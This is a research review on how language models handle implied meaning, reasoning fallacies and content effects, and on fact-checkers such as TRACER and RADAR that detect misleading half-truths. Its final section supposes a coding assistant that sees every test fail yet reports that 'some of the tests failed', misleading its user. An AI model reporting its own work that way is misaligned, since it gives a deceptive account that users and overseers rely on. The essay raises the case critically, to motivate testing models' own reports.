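Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a test called PaCE, described in *Born Pragmatic, Trained to Hallucinate?*, in which the same sentence appears in two contexts. A pacifist who says "war is war" in a speech about suffering means that war is cruel. A logic professor who says it while teaching the law of identity means only that war is identical to itself. The model sees the sentence in one context and chooses between the two meanings. In another pair, "Stop crying" comes either from a nanny soothing a baby or from an engineer who wants to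 end an audio function named after crying.

Linguists chose the ambiguous sentences and GPT-4 wrote the contexts. Three experts then kept just over 3,000 pairs they all agreed on. They rejected a literal context if it left even a 1% chance that the implied meaning was reasonable, so the contexts are deliberately extreme. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each kind of context.

| Model | Implied meaning is right | Literal meaning is right |
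|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.0 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.5 | 77.7 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 88.6 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.3 | 76.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 87.3 | 72.8 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 85.9 | 72.9 |
| MiniMax-01 | 85.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 84.5 | 78.9 |

All nine models did worse when the literal meaning was right, by about 13 points on average. Ten people with no training in linguistics scored 95.5% and 97.0% on a sample of 200 items. However, the instructions for the literal contexts told these people, but not the models, to ignore how people normally speak, so the comparison makes the models look worse than they are.

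Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose a meaning from the context alone, without seeing the sentence. It chose correctly in 90.5% of the literal contexts, compared with 78.1% when it could see the sentence. A familiar phrase can evidently lead a model to choose the wrong meaning in a context that it otherwise handles well. But the result also shows that the context alone is nearly enough to identify the answer. Across both kinds of context, GPT-4o did better without the sentence than with it, so PaCE may partly measure how well a model matches an answer to a context.

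### Over-reading depends on the phrase

PaCE covers four kinds of meaning: implicature, presupposition, speech acts (such as asking "Can you reach the salt?" as a request) and deixis (the use of words such as "he" and "here" that depend on the situation). The table shows GPT-4o's results with the normal prompt and with a strict prompt that told it to interpret everything by its literal definition and not to read between the lines.

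| | Literal, normal prompt | Implied, normal prompt | Literal, strict prompt | Implied, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature | 81.5 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 47.7 |
| Speech acts | 93.5 | 86.5 | 98.2 | 33.9 |
| Presupposition | 57.1 | 82.3 | 69.1 | 76.6 |
| Deixis | 70.9 | 79.7 | 77.5 | 62.8 |

Presuppositions account for much of the over-reading, but their literal meaning is hard to determine. Even in a strange context, "the minister has stopped taking bribes" still presupposes earlier bribes. Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable answers to doubtful questions. All nine models got the same 323 items wrong. Li and colleagues see this as a shared blind spot, but a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern.

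On scalar implicatures, every model read too literally more often than it over-read. The models got 94 to 99% of the literal contexts right but only 65 to 87% of the contexts that called for the implicature. In one item that all nine got wrong, a forger with one crumb left says "I ate some of the doughnut". The expected answer is that the speaker is hiding how much is gone by implying "not all", but the models read "some" as "at least one". This is very close to the engineer's report that some of the tests failed. PaCE is good evidence that models over-read idioms and irony, but it gives no reason to make them more literal about "some".

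### Training, size and thinking

Li and colleagues blame over-reading largely on RLHF, because literal accuracy fell after instruction tuning in the two models they compared, from 76.3% to 76.0% in Qwen3-235B and from 74.1% to 73.1% in DeepSeek-V3.2. Changes this small could be chance, and the "base" version of Qwen3 seems to be an earlier chat model that had already been post-trained. The OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 checkpoints give better evidence about post-training, and those models became more literal about "some".

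Larger models over-read less. Literal accuracy was 68.6% for the Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, 73.0% for the one with 80 billion and 76.0% for the one with 235 billion. Prompting a model to reason in steps also helped, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's literal accuracy from 73.1% to 79.8% while lowering its accuracy on implied meanings by less than two points.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, though. Li and colleagues praise the thinking version of Qwen3-80B for reducing the gap from 14.3 points to 6.2, but only 2.7 points of that reduction came from better literal accuracy. The other 5.4 came from lower accuracy on implied meanings. The strict prompt has the same problem. Overall, it raised GPT-4o's literal accuracy by 9 points but lowered its accuracy on implied meanings by 28. Li and colleagues fairly conclude that the model could already read literally. But telling a model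 to be literal everywhere isn't a solution, and there is no obvious reason why training it to be literal everywhere would be better.

### False alarms in fact-checking

Suppose an insurance policy pays out "if some of your goods are damaged", and a newspaper reports that the policy covers people who lose everything. The report is correct, because "some" in a condition like this includes "all". A checker that always reads "some" as "some but not all" would flag the report, because on that reading the policy excludes a total loss. Similarly, "the witness said the car was blue" is a careful attribution in a court report. A checker that treats "said" as a hint of doubt would search for evidence that the witness was lying, find none and flag the sentence as misleading.

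Such mistakes matter a lot when most claims are honest. If 50 of 1,000 claims are misleading and a checker catches 40 of them but over-reads 10% of the honest ones, it raises 95 false alarms. About 70% of its flags are then wrong, and people would soon ignore them. The real rate of over-reading can't be estimated from PaCE, because its examples involve subjects such as logic professors and audio functions, which rarely appear in news reports.

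### Treating a premise as a question

People also draw conclusions that don't follow under any ordinary standard. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) gives an example with playing cards. A hand contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack. It contains an ace. Most people conclude that it contains a queen, but a hand with an ace, a king, a jack and no queen fits both statements.

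According to the erotetic (question-based) theory of reasoning, people make this inference because they treat the first premise as a question: is this an ace-and-queen hand or a king-and-jack hand? They then take "there is an ace" as the answer and jump to the option that mentions an ace. That option includes a queen, so they conclude that there is one.

The same process can give correct results. Given "if there is an ace, there is a king", people form the question of whether the hand has both an ace and a king, or no ace. When they learn that there is an ace, they validly conclude that there is a king.

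According to the theory, the two cases differ in whether the conclusion still holds after further questions. Suppose you ask whether the king-and-jack hand might also contain an ace. You now have three options: an ace and a queen; a king, a jack and an ace; or a king and a jack without an ace. Learning that there is an ace leaves the first two, and only one of them has a queen, so you no longer conclude that there is a queen. The valid conclusion about the king would still hold after any question of this kind. The theory also predicts that people make the mistake less often when they hear about the ace first, because they can't treat it as the answer to a question that nobody has raised yet. Experiments have confirmed this prediction.

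Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested three early GPT models on 61 problems from a book on the theory. The share of problems on which the model produced a fallacy the theory predicts rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 34% for GPT-4, while the share of correct answers rose from 56% to 64%. They suggest that as a model gets better at imitating human common sense, it also gets better at imitating its failures. This evidence is preliminary because the study covered only three models and 61 problems.

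### Do stronger models make more human mistakes?

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on 38 models. They generated 383 new problems on which the theory predicts people will commit a fallacy, using PyETR, a program that calculates those predictions. Each problem had an invented setting, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that the models couldn't rely on remembered examples.

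In one problem, an astronomer says that moon 2 either is or isn't visible to the naked eye, which is true either way. The astronomer adds that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible, as the theory predicts, but asteroid B might be the only one visible. A logic solver checked whether each conclusion followed from the premises, and PyETR checked whether it was the predicted mistake.

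The models' strength was measured by their rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Stronger models tended to have a larger share of predicted fallacies among their wrong answers. The rank correlation was 0.36, so strength accounts for about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking on that share. A correlation this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time.

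This doesn't show that stronger models reason worse or that they commit more fallacies. Strength had no relation to how often the models were right, and no significant relation to how many fallacies they committed. If errors stay equally common and a larger share of them are fallacies, the number of fallacies should rise too. It didn't clearly rise, which suggests that the effect is small. Richardson and colleagues don't claim that anything about stronger models causes human-like mistakes, and mention that the developers of these models may have trained them on more human reasoning that contains fallacies.

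The scoring also means the test measures restraint more than skill at logic. Any conclusion that follows from the premises counts as correct, and apparently so does "nothing follows", so a model that always gave that answer would get a perfect score. The example prompts tell the models to answer immediately, which encourages hasty conclusions, although the reasoning models could still do some reasoning first.

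Reversing the premises turned many fallacies into correct answers, including half of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% of those by GPT-4.5. People show the same order effect, which is better evidence that the models resemble them than the correlation. Some of the fallacies might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway, since these percentages cover only problems that a model had already failed. All the models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on models from 2026.

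### Believable conclusions

Researchers have studied the same question for longer with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two statements with "all", "some" or "no". *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's PaLM 2 models with 139 people. On syllogisms with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. But the models had trouble with some of the same syllogisms as people. When told that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% give the valid conclusion, that some chemists are not artists. The PaLM 2 models also did very badly on this syllogism.

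People also often accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, or reject a valid one because its conclusion isn't. Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models show these content effects as well. A fact-checker with this fault would accept weak evidence for plausible claims too readily. This fault is perhaps the clearest reason to train models in logic.

The best newer models have almost overcome the problem, at least with syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% correctly. Four models scored less than two points higher when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted, but the gap was 31.6 points for Llama 3.3 70B. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 judged 255 of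 256 syllogisms correctly, though it gave a faulty explanation for 16 of those.

Poddar and colleagues worry that the best models have become formal logic engines that struggle with plausibility, because these models scored only about 52% on "natural language understanding". This concern would be very relevant to the argument against logic training, but the score doesn't measure understanding. The researchers marked the models' answers about validity a second time, using the labels for believability, and never asked the models whether a conclusion was believable. Validity and believability agree in 82 of the 160 syllogisms, so a perfect logician would score 51% however well it understood the world.

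Thinking also reduces content effects. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses arguments such as "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats", which is valid but has a false conclusion. Without thinking, Qwen3-14B accepted 97% of the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of the valid arguments with false conclusions. With thinking, it accepted 95% and 93%, respectively.

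Whether this is progress depends on the task. Bertolazzi and colleagues count it as correct to accept a valid argument that some dogs are cats, while RULEBREAKERS counts it as a mistake to accept a valid argument that Anne is in Stockholm but not in Sweden. Nobody should believe either conclusion. The tests word their questions differently, but a model without any content effect would do very well on the first test and very badly on the second. A fact-checker needs to judge validity and plausibility separately, and to know which one a question is about.

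### Predicting a mistake without making it

Chan and colleagues call human-like reasoning "a feature rather than a bug". At one point they distinguish a model that commits human errors from one that predicts them, but they don't keep to the distinction.

Suppose a newspaper reports that either the mayor met the developer and approved the deal, or the council rushed the deal through and hid its cost. It adds that the mayor did meet the developer. Both statements are true if the mayor met the developer but refused to approve the deal, and the council then rushed it through alone and hid its cost. Many readers will still conclude that the mayor approved the deal, for the same reason they infer a queen from an ace.

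A checker has to predict that readers will draw this conclusion in order to catch the misleading claim, and making the same mistake as the readers helps a model do that. But if the checker has verified only the newspaper's two statements, a model that makes this mistake will also treat the conclusion as supported by the evidence, and will pass the claim.

Prejudice is another reason to separate predicting readers' inferences from making them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a model predicting these inferences may show social biases against minority groups. If a crime report mentions a suspect's nationality for no reason, a checker should predict that some readers will draw a conclusion about everyone from that country, but it should not draw that conclusion itself.

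PyETR shows that a program can predict fallacies without treating them as valid, because a separate solver checks which conclusions follow from the premises. But PyETR needs premises in a formal notation that also marks which points are at issue, and it covers only the kinds of inference that the theory describes. A language model would have to predict fallacies and check conclusions using ordinary text.

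Some evidence suggests that a single model can distinguish what readers would infer from what logically follows. GPT-4 produced a predicted fallacy on 34% of Koralus and Wang-Maścianica's problems when asked what followed, but accepted the fallacious conclusion on only 20% when asked whether it followed, so a model can reject a conclusion that it produces in answer to a different question. Recent models also did well in Yi's test of predicting what readers would infer from real claims, and the best models make very few mistakes with syllogisms. But neither Yi nor the researchers who study fallacies tested the same models on both tasks with the same arguments.

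That would be easy to test. The 139 people in Eisape and colleagues' comparison answered all 64 kinds of syllogism, so researchers could ask a current model what follows from each one and, separately, what most people would say. A model with both abilities would give the valid conclusion about artists and chemists, and also predict that most people get it wrong. The problems would need new wording, because models may have memorised famous fallacies from psychology textbooks. The test matters because Eisape and colleagues found that an imaginary reasoner who always gave valid conclusions matched people's answers rather badly. If logic training left a model able to report only what follows, it would predict readers' conclusions poorly.

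### If good and bad inference share one mechanism

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica infer from the erotetic theory that a model could learn the fallacies from examples of good reasoning alone, because the fallacies and good reasoning both come from treating premises as questions and answers. Removing bad arguments from the training data would then not be enough to prevent fallacies.

Logic training that weakens this habit would damage good common-sense inferences too. But on the theory, people can avoid fallacies without giving up the habit, by asking more questions before they settle on a conclusion. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tried this with a prompt that told models to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives. It corrected 14 of GPT-3.5's 17 fallacies, while an ordinary instruction to reason step by step corrected 4. With GPT-4, the two prompts performed similarly,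 correcting 7 and 8 of 19. The researchers also propose training models on fallacy-prone problems with correct solutions, a kind of logic training. It is unknown whether this would teach a model to ask more questions or only to stop jumping to the first conclusion. If it stopped jumping, it might also get worse at predicting when readers will do so.

Research on models' internal workings suggests that a shared mechanism doesn't make errors inevitable. Kim, Valentino and Freitas found that models learn reasoning mechanisms that don't depend on content but are entangled with knowledge of the world, according to the summary in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026). *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) adds that beliefs interfere through extra parts of the network.

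Bertolazzi and colleagues measured how much a model's internal representations of validity and plausibility overlap. They found a direction for validity by subtracting the model's average internal activity when it answered "invalid" from its average when it answered "valid", and found one for plausibility in the same way, using "true" and "false". The two directions had a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Pushing the model's activity along the plausibility direction could change its verdict on validity, and vice versa.

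But thinking nearly removed the content effect without significantly changing this overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the effect without training, by adding a correction to the model's activity while it judged validity. Without the correction, Qwen2.5-32B was on average 35 points more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched the argument's validity. The correction cut this gap to 7 points and slightly raised overall accuracy. A developer could apply such a correction only when the model checks an inference, and leave it off when the model predicts what readers will infer. Nobody has tried this with implicatures.

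Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models confuse validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises. If so, training on logic puzzles like Morishita and colleagues' should help, because their arbitrary statements give models valid arguments whose premises needn't be true. This is a good reason to teach models that validity doesn't depend on truth, but not to teach them that "some" never suggests "not all".

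It can be hard to teach one without the other, because some apparent fallacies may really be implicatures. People often take "she liked the spinach and the eggs, or she liked the potatoes" to mean that she liked nothing else. If they read the card problem in the same way, the hand contains either an ace and a queen but no king or jack, or a king and a jack but no ace or queen. An ace then does entail a queen, and people who say so are reasoning correctly from what they took the speaker to mean. But the words "at least" discourage this reading, and the reading doesn't easily explain why the order of the premises matters, so it is probably not the whole explanation. Similarly, in the syllogism about artists, if people take "all bakers are chemists" to mean also that all chemists are bakers, it follows that no artists are chemists.

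Marking these answers wrong would then penalise a pragmatic reading as well as a mistake in reasoning. Developers could reduce this risk by making clear in their puzzles that the literal reading is intended, for example by adding that the hand may contain other cards. A model that still infers a queen has made a mistake in reasoning, and correcting it shouldn't teach the model to ignore what speakers imply.

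## Fact-checkers that use both kinds of inference

Some fact-checking programs already predict what a claim implies and then check the implication against evidence. One is TRACER, which Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) describe in *The Missing Parts*. It looks for half-truths, which are accurate claims that omit something that would change how plausible their implied message is. In one example, a politician says that unemployment is at its lowest in half a century and that this shows the government's policies are working. The figure is correct, but most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and many discouraged workers no longer counted as unemployed.

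### How TRACER finds an omission

TRACER takes the verdict of an ordinary fact-checker and reconsiders it in five steps:

1. A small language model sorts the sentences of evidence into those the claim already reflects and those it leaves out. It gets 94% of them right.
2. A fine-tuned GPT-4o mini writes down the claim's intent, the conclusion that the claim is likely to convey.
3. A model lists the assumptions behind the intent. For each one, it asks whether the intent would still hold if the assumption were false, and TRACER drops the assumptions that make no difference.
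4. TRACER searches the omitted evidence for sentences that support or contradict the remaining assumptions, with the help of a model trained to recognise entailment.
5. A final prompt reconsiders the verdict. If the fourth step found nothing, the original verdict stands.

One of the test claims was "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." A fact-checker called HiSS, which splits a claim into parts and checks each one, passed it because bills had risen. TRACER inferred that the claim implies Obama's policies are to blame. It then found that electricity prices had risen faster under Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

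The second and third steps need pragmatic judgement. The fourth is closer to logic, although a trained model does the checking instead of a prover. TRACER is therefore a looser version of the design that Chan and colleagues recommend.

### What the scores mean

Tang and colleagues collected 14,994 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and reduced its six ratings to three. The table shows results, in percentages, on 2,000 claims from 2020 to 2025. The "step-by-step prompt" asks a model to reason before giving a verdict.

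| Checker | Half-truths caught | "Half-true" verdicts that were right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC | 6.9 | 18.2 | 56.9 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 63.8 | 45.0 | 76.3 |
| Step-by-step prompt with TRACER | 79.3 | 48.5 | 78.5 |
| HiSS | 37.9 | 53.7 | 78.3 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 66.8 | 55.3 | 81.9 |

ProgramFC, one of the logic-based programs that Chan and colleagues criticise, missed almost all the half-truths, which fits their complaint about soundness. But most of the checkers used the same language model and differed only in how they used it, so this result isn't evidence about logic training.

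The overall accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because 1,501 of the 2,000 claims are false, so a program that labeled every claim false would score 75%. The gain on half-truths is more meaningful. Adding TRACER to HiSS caught about 117 more of the 406 half-truths, but also wrongly labeled about 87 more claims "half-true".

Only 93 of the test claims were true, so most of the wrong verdicts must have been on false claims. The test therefore can't show how often TRACER would wrongly flag an honest speaker's claim in ordinary use, where true claims are far more common.

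The labels also match misleading claims only loosely. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reproduces PolitiFact's scale, on which a "half true" statement is only partially accurate and a "mostly false" one contains some truth but ignores critical facts that would give a different impression. Tang and colleagues count "half true" statements as half-truths and "mostly false" ones as false, so their half-truths include some claims that are partly wrong, and their false claims probably include some that mislead by omission.

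The evidence comes from PolitiFact's own articles, which makes the task easier. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) warns that such articles often end with an explicit verdict that can give the answer away. Tang and colleagues removed the paragraphs that explain the ruling, but a journalist had already chosen the remaining evidence for its relevance to the claim, and finding the missing facts is often the hardest part of fact-checking.

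TRACER can also infer too much from a claim. When it used only the intent, its F1 score for half-truths, which combines the first two columns of the table, was 50.9. Listing the assumptions as well raised this to 61.2, but the average over all three labels fell from 64.7 to 61.7 because false alarms increased. Dropping the assumptions that made no difference raised the average to 65.7 and lowered the half-truth score by less than a point. So checking each inference is useful, even without formal logic.

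The published examples of half-truths depend on why a politician would mention a figure at all, not on the words "some" or "or". This makes them closer to indirect answers, which models interpret better when they reason before answering. A model that reads "some" literally might therefore do well on political half-truths but miss that the engineer's report about the failed tests is misleading.

### A debate about what is missing

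In a follow-up, *Debating the Unspoken*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the checker find its own evidence. Their program, RADAR, retrieves 20 passages from a collection of about 42,000 documents and gives a language model three roles. A "Politician" makes the best case for the claim, a "Scientist" looks for weak or missing context, and a "Judge" decides whether the claim is true, half-true or false. The debate has up to three rounds, but ends early if the Judge gives a high enough probability both to stopping and to one of the verdicts.

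With GPT-4o mini and retrieved evidence, RADAR's F1 score for half-truths was 56.5, compared with 41.5 for a version without the debate. With all of PolitiFact's evidence, RADAR scored 61.1, about the same as the two checkers that used TRACER. One of these, HiSS, scored 61.5 with TRACER and 51.2 without it. That 10-point gain is smaller than the 16-point gain in the original study, which ran HiSS on a different model.

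The benefit of debating is less clear in a smaller test on 150 claims, 50 with each label. One agent scored 60.0 on half-truths and two agents scored 60.2. Adding the second agent raised the score on false claims from 70.7 to 81.5 but lowered the score on true claims from 53.9 to 46.8, and adding a third lowered the score on true claims to 30.0. These figures are noisy because the test had so few claims, but they are consistent with the researchers' warning that a critic can raise minor points until a true claim looks half-true. On a second dataset, AVeriTeC, RADAR did poorly on half-truths, with an F1 score of 23.8.

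One case shows that a fact-checking system can notice a misleading implication and still rule the claim true. The claim was that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko auctioned his Olympic medal to raise money for the children of Ukraine. He did, but the auction took place in 2012, and readers would connect it with the war that began in 2022. When an ordinary advocate and critic debated the claim, the critic pointed out that this link was misleading, but the Judge still ruled the claim true because it was factually accurate. When the Politician and the Scientist debated it, the Judge called it half-true. The first Judge applied the wrong standard, which a clearer instruction might have fixed.

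The researchers also examined 50 of RADAR's mistakes on PolitiFact claims. In 28 of them, the program had failed to enforce a number, date or restriction stated in the claim, for example by overlooking a mismatch between dates. Another 15 occurred because it interpreted a key term differently in different rounds. Most of these errors are failures of strict reading, the skill logic training is supposed to improve. A developer who avoided logic training to protect pragmatic judgement might therefore end up with a worse detector of half-truths.

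RADAR already runs on Llama 3 8B, so it would be a convenient way to test this. Someone could run it on a Llama model before and after logic training, alongside a control copy, and compare the scores for half-truths.

### Scoring a claim by its follow-on inferences

Chan and colleagues propose a method called claim expansion, which gives formal logic a larger role. A language model lists the inferences that readers are likely to draw from a claim. A logic program then tries to derive each one from verified facts, and the claim's score is the proportion it can derive. The list can be longer for important claims or shorter to save computing time.

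Take the tariff claim again, with only the rise for France verified. A model might list these four inferences:

| Follow-on inference | Derivable from the fact? |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for at least one country will go up. | yes |
| Tariffs won't stay the same everywhere. | yes |
| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up. | yes |
| It is possible that tariffs for other European countries will go up. | no |

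The claim scores 0.75. This is an improvement on an ordinary soundness check, which would have passed the claim without warning. But the score depends heavily on how many harmless inferences the model lists. The same claim would score 0.9 if the model listed nine derivable inferences along with the misleading one, and 0 if it listed only the misleading one.

An honest claim can score lower than a misleading one. Suppose the knowledge base contains the verified sentence "it is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates by 0.5%", and someone repeats it word for word. Readers will infer that a rise hasn't been ruled out, which is derivable, and that the Fed possibly won't raise rates, which isn't. The claim scores 0.5, lower than the misleading claim about tariffs.

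Chan and colleagues raise this false-alarm problem as an objection to adding a second criterion to the soundness test. However, claim expansion only lowers a score, whereas the second criterion would lead to outright rejection.

They suggest using the model's confidence in each inference to discard doubtful ones or give them less weight. This should help with inferences that the model has made up. It doesn't help with the Fed claim, because readers do draw that inference and a good model should be confident that they do. Weighting could even raise the misleading claim's score. If the model's confidence is 0.9 for each of the three harmless inferences about tariffs and 0.5 for the misleading one, the weighted score is 2.7 ÷ 3.2, or 0.84. The model also has to be asked about readers. If it is asked how confident it is that other tariffs may rise, it might answer about trade policy, but the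 checker needs to know how many readers would draw that conclusion.

Another possible fix is to separate inferences that the evidence contradicts from those it merely fails to support. A prover can do this by also trying to derive the opposite of each inference. This would work for the engineer's report, because a log in which every test failed contradicts "some tests passed". But it wouldn't separate the tariff claim from the Fed claim, because nothing in the knowledge base contradicts the idea that other tariffs may rise or that the Fed may hold back.

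It is probably better to expand the evidence as well as the claim. The model would list what readers infer from the claim and what they would infer from the verified facts in their original wording. The checker would then flag only inferences from the first list that the facts neither entail nor invite. The Fed claim would pass, since its source invites the same inference. The tariff claim would fail, since people who read that tariffs for France will go up don't think of other countries. This comparison is close to Yi's definition of a misleading message.

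This repair can fail when the only evidence is misleading. If a company has decided on job cuts but announces that they are "possible", and the checker has only the announcement as evidence, a claim that repeats it will pass. The checker can catch the claim only if the knowledge base contains the decision. It also has to keep the original sentences, not only their formulas.

One unsupported inference should also be enough for a warning if most readers would draw it, even if they would draw many harmless ones too. TRACER doesn't let harmless inferences dilute an unsupported one, because it works with a single intent for each claim. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limitation, since a claim may be vague or convey several things at once.

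A checker could also make false alarms less harmful by adding information instead of issuing a verdict. *Beware of deception* (2023) presents an earlier system that rewrites half-truths into truthful statements. In its example, a claim that electronic gadgets are mandatory for a census omits that the government will provide them. A note that only the rise for France is confirmed would remove the false impression created by the tariff claim. The Fed claim would stay unchanged because there would be nothing to add.

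Chan and colleagues haven't built claim expansion, so nobody knows how well it works. It would also be hard to use on many political claims. "Obama's policies are to blame" has no obvious translation into logic, and a prover can't be used to assess trends in electricity prices. Claim expansion seems best suited to claims with a precise logical structure, while TRACER's looser checks seem better suited to most of the others.

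### Answering early

All these designs need a model that notices what a sentence implies. After thinking, models often no longer infer "not all" from "some", but many still make that inference early in their traces. For questions about what the speaker of a sentence with "some" or "or" believes, Kou and colleagues therefore tried using the answer a model would give after its first 128 tokens of thinking. They let the model finish thinking on all other questions.

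The table compares this with full thinking and with the best prompt found. The middle column covers questions about whether a sentence with "some" or "or" is an adequate description. For these questions, the pragmatic answer counts as correct. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | "Some" and "or" | Literal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, full thinking | 1.2 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, best prompt | 3.5 | 92.0 |
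| Qwen3-8B, early answer | 20.5 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, full thinking | 2.2 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, best prompt | 2.6 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, early answer | 8.1 | 86.3 |

The early answer clearly helps with "some" and "or", but Qwen3-8B still gives the literal answer about four times out of five. Its score on literal questions couldn't have changed, because the method isn't applied to them. Over all the tests, the prompt improved the average by 2.3 points and the early answer improved it by 1.4.

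Kou and colleagues call the method exploratory. They arrived at it after two rounds of experiments, and four remedies they had planned in advance failed. They finalized the method before testing it once on new items, which makes the result more trustworthy. But the two models share a base model, so the method may not work on other models.

Switching thinking off for the same questions would be simpler. This is probably the better option for Qwen3-32B, but the early answer is probably better for Qwen3-8B, because only that model's pragmatic readings rose at first. A developer would have to measure which option works better for each model.

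Neither method helps a model decide when the pragmatic reading is right. A model that answers early may not have considered how much the speaker knows, or whether the speaker later withdraws the implicature. Answering early also requires the program to recognise the relevant questions. In Kou and colleagues' tests, the program could do this from the wording of the prompt, but a news article doesn't come with a question about what its author believes. A fact-checker would have to find the sentences with "some" and "or" and ask about each separately.

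### Teaching and prompting for implied meaning

Developers can also train the ability directly. *Understand the Implication* uses exchanges such as "Can you make a cake?" answered by "Can birds fly?", which means yes. GPT-4o mini was given each exchange with the correct label and explained how the reply leads to it. The researchers also wanted explanations for the wrong label, but the model's explanations mostly still supported the right one, so a linguist wrote 50 templates of typical misunderstandings. The dataset has about 66,200 items.

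They trained three small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on these explanations. The models were about 11 points more accurate on implied answers than models trained on the labels alone. The benefit carried over to presupposition and deixis, which the training didn't cover. Imitating the good explanations usually worked better than DPO on pairs of good and bad ones. The bad explanations may have been too easy to recognise, because they came from 50 templates chosen at random.

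This is encouraging for developers who want both abilities, because it shows that even small models can learn to explain implicatures. But the training data consists of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, so the study doesn't show whether the models would also infer "not all" from "some". The models also had no logic training. A useful experiment would mix these explanations with logic puzzles and test whether the model learns both. It would take little compute with models this small, since all the training in the study took eight hours of processor time.

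Changing the prompt is an even simpler method. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) put a short summary of Grice's theory into the prompt and told models to reason by it. They tested this on 520 multiple-choice questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests, polite lies and remarks that break Grice's maxims. Every model did better with the summary than with an ordinary instruction to think step by step. The gain over the better of two ordinary prompts ranged from 3.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 9.6 for Phi-4. With the summary, GPT-4o exceeded the human score.

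Naming the theory without the summary also helped the larger models by 1 to 3 points, presumably because their pretraining data covered Grice and the name was enough to prompt them to apply his theory. Accuracy was only weakly related to the length of the prompt or the answer, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from extra reasoning alone.

The biggest gains were on irony, and the questions didn't cover "some" or "or". The best prompt in Kou and colleagues' comparison barely changed results on those words, although starting the model's thinking with a sentence about the speaker's intent helped some models. A prompt also can't help if logic training has completely removed the ability it relies on.

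### One model or two

Using separate models for prediction and checking avoids that risk. Developers could then improve the checker without affecting the predictor. They could also test each model separately to see which one needs fixing.

The main drawback is that each step adds errors. If the first model lists the misleading inference 80% of the time and the second correctly rejects it 90% of the time, the system catches 72% of misleading claims. A single model that answers two separate prompts has the same problem, and if it overlooks an implication when it reads the claim, it may also overlook it when it reads the evidence.

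Even so, I would start with one model and two prompts, because this is the cheapest arrangement and current models are fairly good at predicting what readers infer when asked. It is important to ask what most readers would conclude before asking what the evidence supports. The Judge in the Klitschko case shows what can go wrong when one verdict has to cover both questions. A second model is worth adding if tests show that logic training has made the first one worse at predicting readers' inferences.

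Turning thinking off everywhere would be a poor substitute for either arrangement. Models would again make many "not all" inferences, but they would be worse at interpreting indirect answers and presuppositions, which probably matter more in political claims.

### When the model is the speaker

Language models also make claims of their own. A coding assistant that runs tests and sees them all fail could report that "some of the tests failed", and its user would be misled just as the engineer's colleagues were. A model that catches such a sentence in someone else's report may still write one itself.

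In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared how well 14 models judge whether a sentence is appropriate, as listeners, with how well they produce one, as speakers. In one of the three tasks, the model chooses between a weaker and a stronger word, such as "a" and "the" or "all" and "both". Saying "a sun" when there is only one is odd in much the same way as saying "some" when "all" is true. Qwen3 14B was 56 points better at judging these choices than at making them, and Mistral 7B was 36 points better.

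The strongest models didn't follow this pattern. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but were 14 and 18 points worse at judging other choices. GPT-4.1 was also 28 points better as a speaker than as a listener in a task about logical conclusions.

Some of the listeners' advantage comes from how the tasks work. In the logic task, a listener answers "true" or "false" and could be right half the time by guessing, while a speaker has to name a suitable colour. In a task about questions with false assumptions, the listener is shown the false assumption, while the speaker has to notice it unaided. On one set of these questions, Mistral 7B rejected the assumption in 2% of its own answers and scored just over 30% as a judge, which is no better than chance with three labels to choose from.

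The study doesn't test implicature, so it can't show how often models mislead with "some". But it suggests that scoring well at detecting misleading claims is weak evidence that a model avoids making them. Developers would have to test the model's own reports, for example by giving it logs in which every test failed and asking people what they conclude from its summary.

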